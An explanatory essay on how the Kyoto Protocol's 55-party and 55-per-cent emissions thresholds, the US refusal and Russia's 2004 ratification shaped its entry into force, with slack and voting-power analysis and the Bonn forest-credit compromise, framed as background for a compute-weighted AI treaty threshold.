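# The Kyoto Protocol's double entry-into-force threshold, Russia's pivotal ratification, and a compute-weighted threshold for an AI treaty

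## How a treaty enters into force and what Kyoto required of its parties

The Kyoto Protocol is an international treaty that set legally binding limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of developed countries. Governments adopted its text in Kyoto, Japan, on 11 December 1997, but the limits did not become binding for more than seven years. The Protocol could take effect only once enough countries had ratified it and those countries accounted for a large enough share of the developed world's past emissions. After the United States withdrew in 2001, only Russia could supply the missing share. Russia ratified in November 2004 after winning concessions.

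Anyone drafting a treaty to restrict AI development would have to decide which states must join before it binds any of them. One option is to adapt Kyoto's rule, replacing shares of emissions with shares of the world's AI computing capacity. To judge that option, readers need to know a little treaty law and what Kyoto required of its parties.

### From signature to entry into force

When negotiators adopt a treaty, they settle its wording but do not oblige any state to carry it out. Each state then decides whether to join, usually by signing first and ratifying later.

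The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, explains that a state that signs a treaty subject to ratification signals that it intends to ratify later, but takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. A country that has only signed an agreement to cut emissions, for example, does not yet have to cut them. From the moment it signs, however, a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the general rules on making and keeping treaties.

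Governments want this interval because they often need parliamentary approval or new domestic laws before they can keep the promise. Ratification generally has no deadline. According to the United Nations record of Kyoto signatures and ratifications, Australia signed in April 1998 and ratified in December 2007, while Kazakhstan took more than ten years to ratify after signing. The United States signed in November 1998 and never ratified.

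"Ratification" can mean two different acts. Domestically, it means the approval the constitution requires, such as a vote in parliament. Internationally, it means delivering a formal document, signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, which declares that the state consents to the treaty. Only the second act counts towards bringing a treaty into force, so a parliamentary vote alone does not change the state's international position.

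A state's instrument of ratification goes to the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty. States used to exchange these documents with one another, but according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a single custodian replaced this practice as the number of treaties and parties grew. Kyoto's depositary is the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who fills this role for more than 550 treaties and must act impartially. The document takes effect on deposit in New York, and the depositary normally records the day it was received. Histories that date a ratification by a vote or signing ceremony at home can therefore give a different date from the official record.

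A state that did not sign in time can still join in one step by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Iceland joined Kyoto this way. Some states use procedures called acceptance or approval, which also have the same effect. From here on, "ratification" refers to all of these.

Even a state that has ratified a treaty is not bound by it until the treaty enters into force. The Vienna Convention calls a state that has consented to be bound a "contracting State", and calls it a "party" only once the treaty is in force for it. Fiji signed and ratified the Kyoto Protocol on the same day in September 1998, before any other state had ratified, and then waited more than six years for it to enter into force. Romania, the first country with an emissions target to ratify, did so in March 2001 and waited almost four years. In the meantime, such a state has the same limited duty as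 a signatory, to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and that duty holds only as long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

A treaty enters into force in whatever way its negotiators specify in the text. The clause specifying this applies from the day the treaty is adopted, because otherwise nothing could bring the treaty into force. If the text is silent and the negotiators have agreed nothing else, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every state that took part in drawing up and adopting the treaty. Any threshold below unanimity relaxes that default and takes the veto away from most states, though Kyoto's threshold would leave one state with something close to a veto.

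### The climate convention and the national targets

The Protocol grew out of an earlier treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which was adopted on 9 May 1992 and entered into force on 21 March 1994 (United Nations, 1992). By the time of the Kyoto conference, 167 states and the European Union had joined the convention, according to *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997* (1997), an account of the negotiations by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

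Annex I of the convention lists the developed countries, along with Russia and other formerly communist countries that were then moving to market economies. When the European Community approved the convention, it described these Annex I parties as the ones the treaty would commit to measures limiting their emissions. The preamble, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, justifies this division on the grounds that the largest share of past and current emissions had come from developed countries and that states had "common but differentiated responsibilities".

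In 1992, developed countries (the Annex I parties) had agreed only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. In 1995 the convention's members met in Berlin, decided that this was inadequate, and opened talks on stronger commitments. The terms of those talks, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries, so the targets in dispute at Kyoto were for Annex I parties alone. The European Union had proposed a cut of 15 per cent below 1990 levels by 2010, and a Japanese proposal had pointed to 5 per cent. The final text aimed at an overall cut of at least 5 per cent over the years 2008 to 2012.

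Each country had its own target within that total. *The Kyoto Protocol* lists these targets in Annex B, which covers 38 countries and the European Community. Each target is a percentage of the country's emissions in a base year, normally 1990. The European Community and its members had a target of 92 per cent, a cut of 8 per cent. The United States had 93 per cent, and Japan and Canada had 94. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand had 100 per cent, so they only had to keep emissions from rising above their base-year level. Norway could increase its emissions to 101 per cent, Australia to 108 and Iceland to 110. The targets covered six gases or groups of gases, including carbon dioxide, and the Protocol converted them all into one unit according to how strongly each warms the climate.

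No country had to hit its percentage in any particular year. The Protocol treated 2008 to 2012 as a single commitment period and gave each country a total for all five years, its "assigned amount":

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

A country could offset high emissions in one year with lower emissions in another. The assigned amount worked like a stock of allowances, each permitting one tonne of emissions. At the end of the period, a country had to hold at least one allowance for every tonne it had emitted.

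The Protocol allowed no reservations, which are statements by which a joining state can exclude or modify particular provisions for itself. A government that disliked some of the terms could stay out or try to improve them before ratifying.

### Trading, surplus allowances and forests

Countries could sell allowances to one another. Each sale moved allowances from the seller's total to the buyer's, leaving the combined total unchanged. Two other schemes let countries earn credits by paying for projects that reduced emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries. The protocol required trading to be "supplemental" to domestic action but didn't set a limit. A country with allowances left at the end of the period could ask to carry them over to the next.

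Under this system, a country whose economy had shrunk since 1990 could have allowances to spare without adopting any climate policy. Take two invented countries, A and B, each of which emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990. Country A has a target of 100 per cent, so it receives 500 million allowances for the five years. Its heavy industry has since collapsed, and it now emits only 70 million tonnes a year, or 350 million over the period, which leaves it with 150 million spare allowances. Country B has a target of 94 per cent and receives 470 million allowances. Its economy has grown, and it is on course to emit 520 million tonnes over the period, so it is 50 million allowances short. It can cut its emissions or buy 50 million allowances from A. At a made-up price of 10 dollars each, A would receive 500 million dollars and still have 100 million allowances to sell or keep.

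A's spare holdings are surplus allowances, which critics often called "hot air". If B makes its own cuts, the two countries together emit 820 million tonnes. If B buys from A instead, they emit 870 million, because A made no new reduction to free up the allowances it sold. That is still below the 970 million that the two targets permit between them, so B has used room that the agreement had already granted. Both the criticism and this defence are correct, and which seems to matter more depends on whether one compares the outcome with what would have happened without the sale or with the treaty's ceiling.

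Russia and Ukraine were in A's position. Their base year, 1990, fell at the end of the Soviet period, their industrial output dropped steeply in the years that followed, and their targets let them return to their 1990 emissions level. The Protocol was therefore a possible source of income for them. The amount depended on how many buyers there would be, which depended on which other countries joined.

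Forests complicated the accounts further. Growing trees take carbon dioxide out of the air, and negotiators call anything that does so a sink. The delegates at Kyoto accepted that sinks were important but disagreed about how to measure them and whether to include them. IISD records four options under consideration on the eve of the conference, ranging from counting all sinks in both the base year and the target period to leaving forests and land use out of the first period. Brazil and Iceland reasonably argued that the question had to be settled before anyone could fix targets, since a country allowed to count what its forests absorb could emit more and still meet a target of 94 per cent.

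The conference set the targets anyway and settled only part of the question. Article 3 of *The Kyoto Protocol* let countries count the net effect of planting new forests and clearing old ones since 1990. It left for later which other activities affecting forests and farm soils would count, and by what rules. The rules for emissions trading were also undecided. Governments therefore began to consider ratifying without knowing much of what the targets would cost or earn them.

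Forest credits were valuable even to a country that could easily meet its target. Suppose each of the two invented countries receives credits of 2 million tonnes a year, or 10 million over the period. B's shortfall drops from 50 million to 40 million tonnes. A's surplus rises from 150 million to 160 million tonnes, and A can sell all of the extra.

### From adoption to entry into force

According to the United Nations record, governments adopted the Protocol on 11 December 1997, and states could sign it from 16 March 1998 to 15 March 1999. The United States signed on 12 November 1998 and Russia on 11 March 1999. On 23 May 2002 Iceland became the fifty-fifth state to ratify. The European Community and its fifteen members followed together on 31 May, and Japan on 4 June. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force on the ninetieth day after that,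 16 February 2005.

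## The two conditions in Article 25

Article 25 set two conditions for the Kyoto Protocol to enter into force. A count condition requires a given number of states to ratify, and Kyoto's was 55 parties to the climate convention. A weight condition requires that the ratifying states together hold a given share of some quantity, and Kyoto's was 55 per cent of the carbon dioxide that the Annex I parties had emitted in 1990.

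### What the article required

Article 25 has four short paragraphs, quoted here from the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997). The count condition required "not less than 55 Parties to the Convention" to deposit their instruments of ratification. Any party to the 1992 convention could count toward the 55, and Tuvalu counted as much as Japan. A state outside the convention could not join the Protocol.

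The 55 parties had to include enough Annex I parties to meet the emissions threshold, so a developed country's ratification counted toward both conditions. Japan's ratification added one party to the count and 8.5 percentage points to the emissions share, while India's added only to the count.

The second paragraph fixes the figures for the weight condition. They are the 1990 emissions that Annex I parties had reported by the day of the Protocol's adoption, in their first national communications, the reports that convention members file on their emissions and policies. The calculation is:

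weight of the ratifying states = 1990 CO₂ of the Annex I parties that have ratified ÷ 1990 CO₂ of all Annex I parties that reported in time

The treaty would enter into force on the ninetieth day after ratifications had met both conditions, in either order. A state that ratified after the conditions were met had to wait its own ninety days. Liechtenstein deposited its instrument on 3 December 2004, two weeks after Russia, so the Protocol bound it from 3 March 2005 rather than 16 February.

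The European Union joined the Protocol in its own right (as the European Community) alongside its member states. Under the last paragraph of Article 25, an instrument from such an organisation did not count as additional to those of its members, so the sixteen instruments deposited by the Community and its fifteen members counted as fifteen. The rule also prevented the members' emissions, about 24 per cent of the Annex I total, from being counted a second time as the Community's.

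### The emissions table

Delegates at Kyoto wanted the shares settled in advance. According to UNFCCC, the convention's secretariat, the conference decided to annex a table of 1990 emissions to its own report. The table is therefore not one of the Protocol's annexes, although UNFCCC reprinted it in the booklet that contains the treaty. It covers 34 countries. These are the ten largest, from the version in UNFCCC's record of the conference decisions:

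| Country | 1990 CO₂ (million tonnes) | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,957 | 36.1 |
| Russia | 2,389 | 17.4 |
| Japan | 1,173 | 8.5 |
| Germany | 1,012 | 7.4 |
| United Kingdom | 584 | 4.3 |
| Canada | 457 | 3.3 |
| Italy | 429 | 3.1 |
| Poland | 415 | 3.0 |
| France | 367 | 2.7 |
| Australia | 289 | 2.1 |
| The other 24 countries | 1,656 | 12.1 |
| Total | 13,728 | 100.0 |

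Ratifying states had to reach 55 per cent of that total, or about 7,551 million tonnes.

Russia's 17.4 per cent is its share of the emissions of these 34 countries, though accounts of Kyoto often give it as a share of world emissions. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an eyewitness history of the text, reviewed by the chairman of the negotiations, puts three billion tonnes of carbon at just under half of global emissions. That implies a rough world total of a little over six billion tonnes. Russia's 2,389 million tonnes of carbon dioxide contain about 650 million tonnes of carbon, or roughly 11 per cent of the world total. The same calculation gives the United States about 22 per cent.

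Several Annex I countries are missing from the table. Depledge names Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine, which had not submitted a first national communication by 11 December 1997, and calls Ukraine's absence significant because its emissions were so high. All four had targets under the Protocol, and their ratifications counted towards the 55 parties but not towards the required share of emissions. When Ukraine ratified in April 2004, only the emissions condition was still unmet, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to entry into force.

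Belarus and Turkey were also on the Annex I list but not in the table, and neither had a target. Turkey had not yet joined the convention and was asking the conference to take it off the list. The convention entered into force for Belarus only in August 2000, and Croatia had still not filed a national communication by then (UNFCCC, 2000).

### Each condition on its own

The ratification dates give a fair idea of what a count condition alone would have produced. During the negotiations, the Alliance of Small Island States, a group of countries especially exposed to rising seas, proposed a threshold of 30 parties and no weight condition. By the United Nations list, Azerbaijan became the thirtieth party on 28 September 2000. Under the Alliance's rule, the Protocol would have entered into force that December, with working institutions and meetings, but none of its parties, which included Fiji,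 Mexico and Uzbekistan, would have had an emissions target.

A higher count would not have cured this. When Iceland became the fifty-fifth party in May 2002, the only ratifying states with any weight were Iceland itself, Romania and the Czech Republic. Together they held 2.5 per cent. The European Union and Japan did ratify within the next two weeks, but a count condition would have been satisfied whether they came or not. (Governments might of course have ratified in a different order under a different rule, since an early ratification would have bound them sooner.)

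The weight condition guarded against this outcome. A government that accepts a costly limit on its emissions has good reason to want most other large emitters to accept limits too, both to protect the climate and because their industries compete with its own.

A weight condition alone could have let too few countries bring the treaty into force. The United States, Russia and Spain together held 55.4 per cent of the emissions counted, so their three ratifications would have been enough. Only parties to the Protocol could take decisions under it, so those three governments could have settled important rules for every country that joined later. These included the procedures for dealing with countries that missed their targets and the rules for earning credits from projects in developing countries, both of which were due for approval at the parties' first meeting.

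Depledge reports that delegates at Kyoto gave the full conference of the climate convention the job of writing the rules for emissions trading. They did this partly to reassure developing countries, who knew that the Protocol's own meeting would at first include only some of the convention's members.

The count condition ensured some breadth in this smaller meeting. Even if all 38 countries with targets had ratified, the treaty would still have needed at least 17 countries without targets. That was easy to meet in a convention with 167 member states, and developing countries could have blocked the treaty only if nearly all of them had stayed out.

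### How negotiators arrived at 55 and 55

In early 1997 Switzerland, the European Union and Russia all favoured a simple count of parties. Switzerland wanted 20, fewer than the islands' 30, and the European Union had not chosen a number. Russia proposed reusing the convention's own entry-into-force rule. Under that rule, Russia's emissions would have given it no special power over the treaty.

Japan first proposed counting only Annex I parties. The United States wanted ratification by countries with a given percentage of global emissions. Iran and several other states proposed that every Annex I party should have to ratify, after first carrying out its existing commitments under the convention. This would have given every Annex I party a veto, including Iceland, whose share in the table rounds to zero. Norway proposed the combination that survived, suggesting 50 parties together with 75 per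 cent of Annex I emissions.

Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the negotiations, adopted Norway's structure in his October 1997 draft but changed the quantity. The draft published by the UNFCCC required fifty ratifications from countries whose 1990 carbon dioxide emissions totalled at least three billion tonnes of carbon. Developing countries' emissions would also count. An earlier version had required half of total emissions, which the governments Estrada consulted found too imprecise.

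The fixed tonnage was flawed because the treaty could not have entered into force without the United States until developing countries officially reported their emissions. Three billion tonnes of carbon is about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The 34 countries in the later table emitted 13.7 billion tonnes, but only 8.8 billion without the United States. The draft relied on figures from national communications, and Depledge notes that developing countries had not yet officially communicated any.

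By the second week at Kyoto, negotiators had narrowed the options to a minimum number of parties plus a minimum percentage of either Annex I emissions or Annex I countries. Takao Shibata of Japan, who chaired the group working on the clause, suggested 50 parties and 60 per cent of emissions. Japan and Canada called for 75 per cent. The Group of 77 and China, the negotiating bloc of developing countries, would accept no more than 50 per cent. IISD adds that the bloc was willing to go up to 60 per cent if the clause counted Annex I countries rather than their emissions, which would have given the United States the same weight as Luxembourg.

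Estrada put 50, 60 and 75 per cent into the text as options. He insisted on a footnote to tell ministers that 75 per cent would let one party veto the treaty. The footnote did not name that party, but it was the United States, which had 36.1 per cent and so left the others with only 63.9. His next draft required 60 parties and 60 per cent, roughly midway between the proposals. The draft after that lowered these to 55 parties and 55 per cent. Depledge explains that the lower count was closer to the convention's practice, that the lower percentage reduced the power of any one or two countries to block the treaty, and that both changes moved towards the developing countries' position.

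In the final session, Canada tried to raise the emissions threshold to 65 per cent and Japan to 60, while the Marshall Islands asked to keep 55. Estrada ruled that there was no consensus to change his figures, so they stayed. The 55 per cent was a compromise he had offered as chairman on the last night, and was not based on a formula. At 65 per cent, the United States would again have had a veto.

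### What the weight measured

The Protocol's targets covered six gases, but the weight condition counted only carbon dioxide. Japan had proposed this, while Norway and the United States had wanted to include all emissions. The table also leaves out emissions from forests and land use, because countries had reported them in different ways. Both omissions made the numbers harder to dispute, but they also made a country's weight a less accurate measure of what it had at stake.

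Under the Protocol's accounting rules, a country whose land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could include those emissions in its base year, which gave it a larger allowance. Australia declared when it ratified that it qualified. Its land-use emissions therefore raised the amount it could emit without raising its 2.1 per cent weight in the entry-into-force threshold. New Zealand, where much of the warming effect comes from livestock methane, also had less weight than it would have had under a six-gas measure.

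The restriction to developed countries was partly practical, because a global measure would have needed official figures that did not exist. A technical review before Kyoto suggested using other authoritative data, but the negotiators did not take this up. The restriction also made sense in principle, because only developed countries were taking on targets. But the smaller base increased the share of every large emitter on the list. The United States went from about 22 per cent of world emissions to 36 per cent of Annex I emissions, and Russia went from about 11 to 17 per cent. The restriction also meant that no developing country, however much it emitted, could make up for a developed country that did not join.

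The third choice was to fix the figures permanently. Estrada's October draft had also used 1990 as the year, but it took the numbers from each country's *most recent* communication, so a country could correct its figure or report late and still count. Under the final text, only first communications filed by the day of adoption counted. According to Depledge, the use of reported figures was meant to prevent challenges to the numbers. Fixing them also meant that every government could work out what a given ratification would add, and none could gain influence by emitting more or revising its statistics.

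The drawback was that the weights went out of date. The weight assigned to Russia still reflected the late-Soviet economy long after Russian industry had shrunk. A report filed by Ukraine in 1998 would have been too late to give it any weight.

### Who could block the treaty at adoption

A single country can block a weight condition only if the others cannot reach the threshold without it. With a threshold of 55 per cent, the country would need a share of more than 45 per cent. The United States had 36.1 per cent and Russia 17.4 per cent, so in December 1997 no single state could block the Protocol. The fifteen members of the European Union together had 24.2 per cent, so they could not block it either.

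The last-minute drop in the threshold from 60 to 55 per cent left fewer countries able to block the treaty together with the United States. Russia, Japan, Germany or the United Kingdom could each have done so at 60 per cent, but only Russia could at 55. Without the United States and Japan, the remaining countries held 55.3 per cent of the emissions counted, so losing Denmark as well would have kept the treaty from entering into force.

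Depledge states in a footnote that any two of the United States, the European Union and Russia could together prevent entry into force. The table supports this for both pairs that include the United States, but not for the European Union and Russia. Their combined 41.6 per cent would have left 58.4 per cent among the other countries, enough to meet the threshold. They could have blocked the treaty at 60 per cent, the figure Estrada had just given up. The United States and Russia were the only two individual states that could together block the Protocol, and neither could do so alone.

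## How the US withdrawal made Russia indispensable

If either the United States or Russia refused to ratify, the other would gain a veto. In March 2001 the United States refused.

### Slack

A treaty's slack measures how much weight it can afford to lose:

slack = combined weight of all states still willing to ratify − weight the treaty requires

The first term includes states that have already ratified and states that still might. A state is an indispensable party if its weight exceeds the slack, because the other willing states then fall short of the threshold. If its weight equals the slack, the others just reach the threshold and its ratification is not needed. If the slack is negative, the treaty cannot enter into force unless a state that has refused changes its mind.

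If every country in the 1990 emissions table had been willing to ratify, Kyoto's slack would have been 100 − 55 = 45 percentage points, more than any single country's weight.

Slack depends on what governments intend to do, so it can shrink without any change in the official record. The United States had not ratified by 2001, so its refusal did not reduce the running total, but it lowered the highest total still possible.

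### The American refusal

The Senate had set conditions for American participation before the Protocol existed. Under the US Constitution, a president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty. In July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference ended, Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel and 63 co-sponsors put forward the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It advised against signing any agreement that set new emission limits for Annex I parties without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

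The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes in favour and none against, with five senators not voting. The resolution expressed the Senate's opinion and did not bind the president, but a treaty that failed the resolution's tests had little chance of winning 67 votes.

Kyoto was bound to fail the resolution's test on developing countries, because the Berlin Mandate had already ruled out new commitments for them. Elena McLean and Randall Stone report in their paper *The Kyoto Protocol* that European negotiators took the resolution for a bargaining tactic and assumed that President Bill Clinton could still win over enough senators.

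Clinton never asked the Senate to approve the Protocol. When the United States signed in November 1998, the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1998) called the Protocol "a work in progress" and said Clinton would not submit it to the Senate without "meaningful participation" by key developing countries. It also welcomed Argentina's promise the day before to take on a binding target, the first such pledge from a developing country. Gore (1998) repeated the condition in *Statement by Vice President Gore on the United States' Signing*.

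President George W. Bush, who took office in January 2001, rejected the treaty. The White House's *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), dated 13 March, gives two reasons: the Protocol exempted 80 per cent of the world, including China and India, and it would seriously harm the American economy. These reasons closely match the Senate's two tests, and Bush cited the 95–0 vote in support. He also opposed mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from American power plants, citing high energy prices and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge" about climate change.

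On 28 March reporters asked Bush's press secretary, Ari Fleischer, whether the United States was pulling out. International Information Programs' *Excerpts* (2001), a State Department transcript, records his reply that there was "nothing to withdraw from" because the treaty was not in force. This was legally correct. The American decision is usually called a "withdrawal", but the United States never became a party to the treaty.

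Fleischer also said that the Senate had voted 95–0 against ratification, but the Senate never voted on the Protocol. He said that only one of the 55 countries needed, Romania, had ratified. According to the United Nations list, 33 countries had ratified, though Romania was the only one of them in the emissions table.

In June Bush called the Protocol "fatally flawed in fundamental ways". The White House's *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change* (2001) lists further objections: the targets were arbitrary, many countries could not meet them, and the treaty omitted soot and ground-level ozone, both of which warm the climate.

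The economic objection had some substance. The American target was 7 per cent below the 1990 level, but emissions had grown a great deal since then. Böhringer and Vogt, in *The Dismantling of a Breakthrough*, calculated that meeting the target would have meant a cut of about 31 per cent from the level the US Department of Energy forecast for 2010. Using a model of the world economy, they put the cost at 92 dollars per American a year if countries could not trade allowances, against 23 dollars per European. They argue that American voters were unwilling to pay that much. Their estimate leaves out any benefit from a more stable climate, because they assume current voters would hardly notice it. It may help explain why Bush refused, but it does not show that refusing was in the country's long-term interest.

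### The slack after the withdrawal

The 33 countries in the table other than the United States had 63.9 per cent of the emissions, 8.9 points above the 55 per cent threshold. Russia's share was 17.4 per cent, almost twice that margin.

Japan, with 8.5 per cent, was not quite indispensable. Without Japan and the United States, the other Annex I countries could still have passed the 55 per cent threshold by about 47 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly the annual emissions of Switzerland.

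Australia also stayed out, until December 2007. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, a study of how six governments decided on Kyoto, identifies Australia and the United States as the two that did not ratify. Australia had only 2.1 per cent of the emissions, but its absence cut the slack to 6.8 points, less than either Japan's or Germany's share.

| States refusing to ratify | Weight still available (%) | Slack (points) | Indispensable states |
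|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 45.0 | None |
| United States | 63.9 | 8.9 | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8 | 6.8 | Russia, Japan, Germany |

A small state's refusal can therefore give a larger one a veto. Japan's bargaining position depended on whether other governments expected Australia to ratify, but once the United States withdrew, Russia was indispensable whatever any other country decided.

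A somewhat lower threshold would not have removed Russia's veto. Countries other than the United States and Russia had 46.5 per cent, so even the 50 per cent threshold that developing countries had wanted at Kyoto would have required Russia's ratification. To remove the veto, negotiators would have had to set the threshold at about 46 per cent, or 44 if they also allowed for Australia's absence.

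Groups of states can be indispensable too. The fifteen members of the European Union together held 24.2 per cent, far more than the slack. Canada, Japan, Australia and New Zealand together held 14.2 per cent, and Böhringer and Vogt correctly treat them as a bloc that could have stopped the treaty. Unlike Russia, none of the four could have done so alone after the American withdrawal, so they would have had to stay together.

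### The count from 2001 to 2004

The table below combines dates from the United Nations record with official emissions figures from the UNFCCC. It leaves out ratifications by countries that had no weight in the emissions threshold.

| Date | Countries ratifying | Share of 1990 emissions reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2001 | Romania | 1.2 |
| 15 November 2001 | Czech Republic | 2.5 |
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland | 2.5 |
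| 30–31 May 2002 | Norway, the fifteen EU members, Slovakia | 27.4 |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0 |
| July–October 2002 | Latvia, Bulgaria, Hungary, Estonia | 37.5 |
| 13 December 2002 | Poland | 40.5 |
| 17 December 2002 | Canada | 43.9 |
| 19 December 2002 | New Zealand | 44.1 |
| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 |

Iceland's accession met the count condition, and eight days later the European Union's members added 24.2 percentage points toward the emissions condition. Once Japan had ratified, it could no longer bargain by threatening to stay out, even though the treaty could not enter into force without its emissions.

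Russia's ratification had been necessary since March 2001, but it would not have been enough until the other ratifying countries accounted for 37.6 per cent of the counted emissions. After Estonia ratified in October 2002, they accounted for 37.5 per cent, about 10 million tonnes short. Poland's ratification on 13 December closed this gap, and from that day Russia could bring the treaty into force whenever it chose.

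Canada's ratification four days later was therefore not essential as long as Russia ratified, and it could not replace Russia's. It still mattered politically, because Canada was a large energy producer whose economy was closely tied to that of the United States.

After Switzerland ratified in July 2003, the share stayed at 44.4 per cent for sixteen months. Another sixteen countries joined in that time, including Ukraine, Israel and the Philippines, but none of them was in the emissions table used to calculate the share. The only countries in the table that had not ratified were the United States, Russia, Australia, Monaco and Liechtenstein. The last three together held 2.1 points, too few to close the 10.6-point gap to the 55 per cent threshold.

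Russia handed over its instrument of ratification in Nairobi during a special session of the United Nations Security Council on Sudan. According to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*, the Protocol would bind 128 parties. Russia's ratification raised the parties' share of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions to 61.8 per cent. The United States, Australia and two very small states accounted for the rest.

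### Russia's weight in 1990 and later

Russia's fixed weight in the threshold was 17.4 per cent, but its share of Annex I emissions had fallen to about 13 per cent by the early 2000s. This estimate applies two reported changes to the 1990 table. Henry and Sundstrom (2007), in *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol*, put the fall in Russia's emissions between 1990 and 2000 at 30 per cent, and the UNFCCC reported a 6.3 per cent fall in greenhouse gases for the Annex I parties as a whole between 1990 and 2002. The estimate is rough because the two falls cover different periods and the second includes gases other than carbon dioxide.

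The fixed base year gave Russia about a third more weight than its emissions around 2000 would have, but Russia would have had a veto even with updated figures. Its share would have been 13 per cent, still more than the slack of 8.9 points, and updating every country's figures would also have reduced the slack, because American emissions had risen.

The forecasts in Böhringer and Vogt show the size of this effect. The former Soviet Union, including Ukraine, falls from about 25 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions in 1990 to 16 per cent in 2010, while the American share rises from 33 to 41 per cent. With the 2010 shares, if the US had refused to join, the other industrialised countries together would have exceeded a 55 per cent threshold by only 4 points. Russia produced well over half of the former Soviet Union's emissions, so it would still have been indispensable. Japan,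 at 7.5 per cent, would have been too, even if Australia had joined.

Updating the weights would therefore have reduced Russia's weight but increased the number of states that could block the treaty. Russia's veto came mainly from the 55 per cent threshold and the refusal of the United States, which held more than a third of the weight, to ratify. Even so, the fixed base year made the treaty depend on Russia, which could meet its target without cutting emissions.

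### Indispensability and voting power

Political scientists and economists often measure influence under weighted rules with a power index. The Banzhaf index considers every combination of states that might ratify. A state is critical to a combination if the combination meets the threshold with that state but not without it. The index counts how often each state is critical and expresses that count as a share of the total for all states. The Shapley–Shubik index instead considers every order in which states could join and counts how often each state takes the total over the threshold.

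Power in this sense can differ greatly from weight. Le Tensorer and Merlin, in *On the Power Distribution among the Parties of the UNFCCC*, give the example of three shareholders who hold 49, 2 and 49 per cent of a company that decides by majority. Any two of them can pass a decision, so all three have equal power and none is indispensable.

They calculate that the United States, while still taking part in Kyoto, had 50.8 per cent of the voting power, compared with 9.2 per cent for Russia and 6.5 per cent for Japan. Their calculation included Ukraine and used slightly different emissions figures from the official ones. When they treated the European Union as a single player, the American share fell to 41.4 per cent. The index therefore gave the United States far more power than any other country, even though it could not block the treaty alone.

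The official table allows a comparison before and after the withdrawal. These approximate Banzhaf figures treat the European Union as one player and ignore the count condition, which was easy to meet:

| | United States taking part (%) | United States refusing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41 | – |
| European Union | 21 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 25 |
| Japan | 7 | 25 |
| All others together | 11 | 25 |

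*Who benefits from the US withdrawal of the Kyoto Protocol?* (Lahrach, Le Tensorer and Merlin, 2005) also reports that the withdrawal increased the voting power of both Japan and Russia. Japan gained much more, but only Russia acquired a veto.

Japan's score is so high because the treaty could enter into force without it only if nearly everyone else ratified. If Japan refused, the treaty could still take effect without Switzerland or Norway, but not without both. Japan was therefore critical to more than 99 per cent of the combinations that met the threshold, while Russia was critical to all of them. This difference barely affects the index, but it mattered in negotiations, because other governments could in principle have made up for a Japanese refusal by getting everyone else to ratify, but could not have made up for a Russian one.

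The index also treats every combination of states as equally likely. This is reasonable when judging a voting rule before anyone knows how governments will act, but by 2001 governments knew a good deal about one another. The European Union scored as high as Russia and was just as indispensable, but it was the treaty's main supporter, so no one would have believed a threat from it to stay out. Other governments could believe that Russia might refuse, because it had not committed itself.

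## Concessions on forests at Bonn and Marrakesh

After the United States withdrew, governments first bargained over the Protocol's own rules. The Protocol had left open how much credit a country could claim for carbon absorbed by its existing forests. Governments failed to settle this at The Hague in November 2000 and tried again in Bonn in July 2001, four months after Bush rejected the treaty.

By then the European Union needed partners. According to IISD's *Summary report, 16–27 July 2001* (2001), it had sent diplomatic missions to Japan, Australia, Canada, Russia and Iran to keep up support for the Protocol, and Japan had still not made clear whether it would ratify. Japan, Russia, Canada and Australia had been in a loose coalition with the United States called the Umbrella Group. Dessai (2001) recounts in *The climate regime from The Hague to Marrakech* that the four now became known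 as the "Gang of Four".

### The Bonn agreement

Jan Pronk, the Dutch environment minister who presided over the talks, proposed a compromise on 21 July, and ministers approved it two days later. They spent the last night arguing over penalties for countries that missed their targets, which Japan opposed most strongly. The final text dropped a requirement to pay for environmental damage and postponed deciding whether penalties would be legally binding. The European Union also gave up its demand for a numerical limit on emissions trading. IISD's *Daily report for 21–23 July 2001* (2001) reports that some participants thought the rest of the Umbrella Group had "held all the cards" with the United States gone.

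The forest rules are in UNFCCC's *Implementation of the Buenos Aires Plan of Action* (2001), the text of the Bonn agreement. A country that chose to count forest management would measure how much carbon its managed forests gained from 2008 to 2012. If its planting and clearing since 1990 had released more carbon than they absorbed, it could use the gain to cancel that loss, up to 8.2 million tonnes of carbon a year (later 9.0 million). Any remaining gain would increase its assigned amount for the five years, up to five times its annual national cap.

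For farmland, a country could count only the improvement over its base year. It did not have to subtract a base-year figure for forest management, so a managed forest growing exactly as fast as in 1990 could still earn credit.

The caps were meant to compensate for this. Negotiators started from national and United Nations forest data and subtracted 85 per cent to exclude growth caused by extra carbon dioxide in the air, nitrogen pollution, or the age of trees planted before 1990. They also applied a limit of 3 per cent and considered "national circumstances", including how much effort a country would need to meet its target.

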